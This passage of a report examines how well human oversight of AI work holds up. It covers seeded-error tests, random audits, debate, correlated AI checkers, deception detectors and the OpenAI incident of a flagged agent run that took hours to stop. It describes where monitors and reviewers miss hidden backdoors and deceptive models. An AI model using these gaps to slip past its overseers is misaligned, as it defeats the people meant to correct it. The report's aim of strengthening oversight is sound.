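Here *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If an overseer rejects good and bad work equally often, *d*′ is 0, which is complete verification collapse. The *EduPanel* experts scored about 1.1, and the discriminating overseer in the first table of this report would score 2.1. The people who tested Claude Code's approval prompts scored about 0.2 after 50 prompts, by the earlier estimates. A test with 100 bad items and 100 good ones has a standard error of roughly 0.25, so it can distinguish a competent overseer from one in collapse but could easily miss a small decline.

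Airports have long tested their staff this way. According to GAO, the US government's audit office, the Transportation Security Administration adds pictures of fictional guns and explosives to X-ray images of real bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains that a screener who spots one learns immediately that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take remedial training. But the auditors found that airports' reports of the results were incomplete, partly because of incompatible software, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*.

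*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test for AI developers. A tester would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, among the work of AI agents and count how many got past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Pistillo and Mengesha's organisation, Apollo Research, has already tested automated monitors from Anthropic and OpenAI with planted failures. Nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

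Tests with planted errors probably make overseers look better than they are, because people may take more care when they suspect a test. Planted items can also be easy to recognise. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) notes that some of the images airports plant look unrealistic.

The choice of test errors also matters. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI systems may make mistakes unlike human ones. An overseer who catches 80% of the errors a colleague invented for a test may therefore catch a much smaller share of the AI's own. Testers can reuse mistakes that an AI system has made, but only those that someone has found.

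### Random audits

An auditor checks a few items far more thoroughly than anyone could check the full set. If she picks them at random, she can also draw conclusions about the items she did not check.

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random items contain no errors is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, and it is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If an auditor checks 300 items and finds no errors, she can be reasonably confident that the error rate is below 1%. She needs 3,000 items without an error to support a rate below 0.1%. If she finds one error in 300 items, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

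This bound assumes that an audit never misses an error. If audits catch only a share *s* of errors, the bound becomes 3/(*ns*). Auditors who caught 44% of errors, like the experts in *EduPanel*, could conclude only that the error rate was below about 2.3% after 300 audits that found no errors. Seeded errors are one way to estimate *s*.

The bound also applies only to the kind of work that was audited. A thousand clean audits of bug fixes provide no bound for redesigns, and a new version of the model may require a new set of audits.

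Human review at AI companies is often not random. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's most-used internal platform produces an estimated 50 to 100 million records of AI activity a week. Monitors flag about 100,000 of these, and people read about 50 of the flagged records. Reading flagged records is a sensible way to look for problems, but it can't show how much the monitors miss. If people instead read 50 random records a week and found nothing wrong for a year, the upper bound on the share of bad records would be about 0.12%, which still allows more than 50,000 bad records a week. Random audits can show that ordinary errors are uncommon, but they can't show that disasters are rare enough to ignore.

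*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in American food aid payments, supports checking some unflagged cases as well. When the AI flagged 60% of the detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions could reach the target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 could reach it by also reviewing other cases in the ordinary way.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

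Someone who sees the AI's answer first may look mainly for reasons to agree with it. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways to interrupt this habit. Some participants had to decide before the AI's recommendation appeared, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs led to less overreliance than showing the recommendation with an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which may discourage companies from using them.

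Later evidence is less encouraging. In Pesapane's experiment with altered recommendations, deciding first seemed to help little. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) conclude from this research that an interruption helps only if it makes people think, not if they come to click through it out of habit.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer also keeps the person's opinion independent of the AI's. Suppose a yes-or-no question comes up for many patients. A doctor is right 80% of the time and an AI 90%, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 74% of patients, and when they agree they will be right 97% of the time. The hospital can then send the other 26% to a second doctor. If the first doctor had seen the AI's answer and been swayed by it, the two would agree more often, but their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right.

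The method requires a person who can do the task unaided and has time to do it, so it gives up much of the time AI was supposed to save. It also helps little with work beyond the overseer's ability.

### Better displays of an agent's work

Seeded errors and audits provide evidence of how well a system or its overseer performs. Lee and See note that people also base trust on how a system works, which is one reason developers show users a record of an AI agent's steps. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues examined such records in three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. The participants in each study were 12 employees of a large technology company.

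In the first study, people ran the agent on three tasks at once and could step in when they wanted. One of nine attempts to order a pizza went wrong, but ten of twelve attempts to calculate the savings from annual aquarium passes did. In six attempts, the agent estimated a child's price that it couldn't find. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer.

The second study compared three kinds of summary of an agent's finished work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The ranking is uncertain because the designs were tested on different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

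For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the checklist and compared it with the ordinary record. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the old one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The detailed results imply that people accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The whole gain came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the old one. People who found an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one.

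The new interface had a larger effect on confidence. Among people who accepted a wrong answer, confidence rose from 3.6 out of 7 with the old interface to 4.8 with the new one. Among those who accepted a right answer, it fell from 5.1 to 4.7. Low confidence was no longer a sign that an accepted answer might be wrong, so resolution, in Lee and See's terms, got worse. The numbers are small, but nothing in them suggests that people found more errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have been part of the cause. A tick appeared beside any requirement that the agent's record listed as complete, even if the record was wrong.

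Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, cites studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency. The information displayed with an answer is therefore most useful when it leads people to something that could show the answer to be wrong, such as an aquarium's own price list when the AI has quoted its prices.

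### Critiques and debate

An overseer can use another AI system to look for mistakes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 of them, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the test doesn't show how much of a person's time these systems would waste.

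An AI reviewer also needs something to check the work against. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked short financial briefs, some with a wrong figure planted in them. It caught about a third of the errors when it could look up one line in the companies' accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine.

Critiques work less well when the overseer can't tell whether a criticism is fair. Debate is meant to solve this by letting the other side reply. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports trials with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve.

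That 16-point rise is less impressive than it looks. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. If everyone had ignored the debate and guessed, accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. The percentages imply that roughly 90 people judged these debates. If a group that size guessed, it would do at least this well about one time in eleven.

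When the researchers pooled several people's answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Of the people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74% were right, compared with 61% of everyone who read a debate in the same conditions.

Debate had mixed results when the AI judges were weaker than the debaters. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of four oversight methods in which debate did best. All four became less successful as the system being overseen grew stronger, which is when people would need them most.

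### Checkers that make the same mistakes

As with agreement between AI systems, shared mistakes make a second check less useful. Suppose each of two AI checkers misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 1% of errors get past both. If the second misses 60% of the errors the first missed, 6% get past both.

The 60% figure is realistic for leading models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI models judge which of two answers was better. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). The imaginary pair of checkers above has the same correlation.

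Hossain and colleagues convert correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* the average correlation. Ten judges, built from five smaller models that each used two styles of prompt, had an average correlation of 0.21 and provided about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models provided as much as 1.4. Mixing strong and weak models made a group's errors more independent, but not necessarily its verdicts more accurate. A mixed group of 11 was right 91.5% of the time by majority vote, and the three leading models alone were right 93.3% of the time.

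Changing the type of AI may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge. People may be more useful as second checkers, even if they are less accurate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* puts the typical correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3, far below that of the AI models it tested. An organisation can measure how much its own checkers' errors overlap by giving them the same seeded errors and counting how many they miss together.

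### Reading a model's internal activity

An overseer who can't judge a piece of work might still want to know whether the AI was trying to deceive her. The AI's behaviour may not reveal this. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had trained to misbehave.

Some researchers examine a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. For example, they can train a simple classifier to distinguish activity recorded when the model was honest from activity recorded when it lied. Other tools translate parts of the activity into text. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

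If deception is rare, most of a detector's flags will be false, as with the software that looks for bleeding on brain scans. For example, if one output in 1,000 is deceptive, and a detector flags 90% of deceptive outputs and 1% of honest ones, only about one flag in 12 will be correct.

Researchers need cases where they know whether a model was deceptive, both to build a deception detector and to test it. Its success on these cases may not carry over to a more capable model or to work that nobody can check. The detector also won't find honest mistakes. A model that miscalculates a drug dose may show no internal sign that anything is wrong.

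### Saving attention for irreversible steps

To avoid approval by habit, Shi and DiFranzo want people to focus on consequential steps that are hard to reverse, very uncertain steps, and steps that affect other people. People have to check a step before it happens, because reviewing a payment that has already gone through can't stop it.

In one review of 63 public papers, manuals and other documents about AI agents, 40 clearly showed how the agent used tools. Only six made clear where someone could stop the agent, and only two explained how to recover from a wrong action. Developers may have controls that they don't describe in public.

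Monitoring afterwards can be too slow. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but it took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

Fewer approval prompts don't guarantee careful decisions, since most of Anthropic's testers approved the planted dangerous command even early in a session. The overseer also needs evidence, such as a trial run that lists the files a command would delete. Backups, spending limits and delays are more dependable because they still work when the overseer isn't paying attention, but somebody has to recognise in advance which steps are irreversible.

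### Keeping the skill to check

Most of these methods need people who can still check some of the work without AI. Gan and Gan model an organisation that has both an automated checker and human reviewers, and has to decide how much to spend on the reviewers' practice and training. The better the automated checker, the fewer extra errors a skilled reviewer catches while it is working. The organisation therefore spends less on skill, and has less of it when the checker fails. In one simulation:

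| Automated checker | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails |
|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% |

These figures come from assumptions, not measurements. A better checker lowers the organisation's total expected cost, so the organisation isn't being careless. But it becomes more vulnerable to an interruption, especially at the start. It begins to rebuild its skill at once, and the gap between the best and worst rows shrinks to six percentage points after ten periods.

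Retraining people after a failure may come too late. If reviewers lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to help, they need about 37% more skill than the minimum when the failure begins (1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.37). Meanwhile, the organisation can compensate by rejecting more work. In the simulation with the best checker, raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 20% increased the share of errors caught at the start of the failure from 21.5% to 50.6%.

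Some industries already require practice. To keep a licence active, an American nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for people who check AI work: a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests on cases with known answers, and supervision for anyone who falls behind. Such rules also require records of how much people practise. In 2016, government auditors found that the US aviation regulator was poorly placed to know how often airline pilots flew manually, although it had encouraged them to do so.

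Reviewers could check a random share of the work before seeing any AI verdict on it. This would keep them in practice and keep their opinions independent. If the checks were thorough enough, the findings would also serve as a random audit.

### When nobody can establish the right answer

Random audits lose most of their value when no auditor can tell whether the work is right, because even a thorough audit then produces only another opinion. Having people decide before they see the AI's answer keeps their opinions independent, but those opinions may still be guesses. Practice has little effect if nobody learns which judgments were correct. A good display can at least show which parts someone can check, such as the arithmetic in a ten-year strategy.

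Researchers developed debate partly for AI work that people cannot check, and internal monitoring might also help. But researchers can measure how well either method works only on tasks where they know the answer. Using these methods on uncheckable tasks means assuming that the results carry over, which is uncertain. Occasionally people can avoid that assumption by finding a new way to check the work, as they have for mathematical proofs.

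Deliberately planted errors can reveal verification collapse, but they can't rule it out. Even when nobody knows whether a strategy is good, a tester can make it worse, for instance by removing the funding for a step that the rest of the plan depends on. If directors approve the damaged version as often as the original, their approval doesn't indicate whether a strategy has that kind of flaw. If they reject it more often, they can recognise that flaw, but they may still be unable to tell a good strategy from a bad one.

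Limiting what an AI's work can affect is the most dependable protection, because nobody has to judge whether the work is right. A company can try a strategy in one region before adopting it everywhere, and it can keep an AI agent away from data it must not lose. Limiting the effects is harder when a decision can't be made on a small scale or reversed, which may be true of the decision to train a much more powerful AI model.
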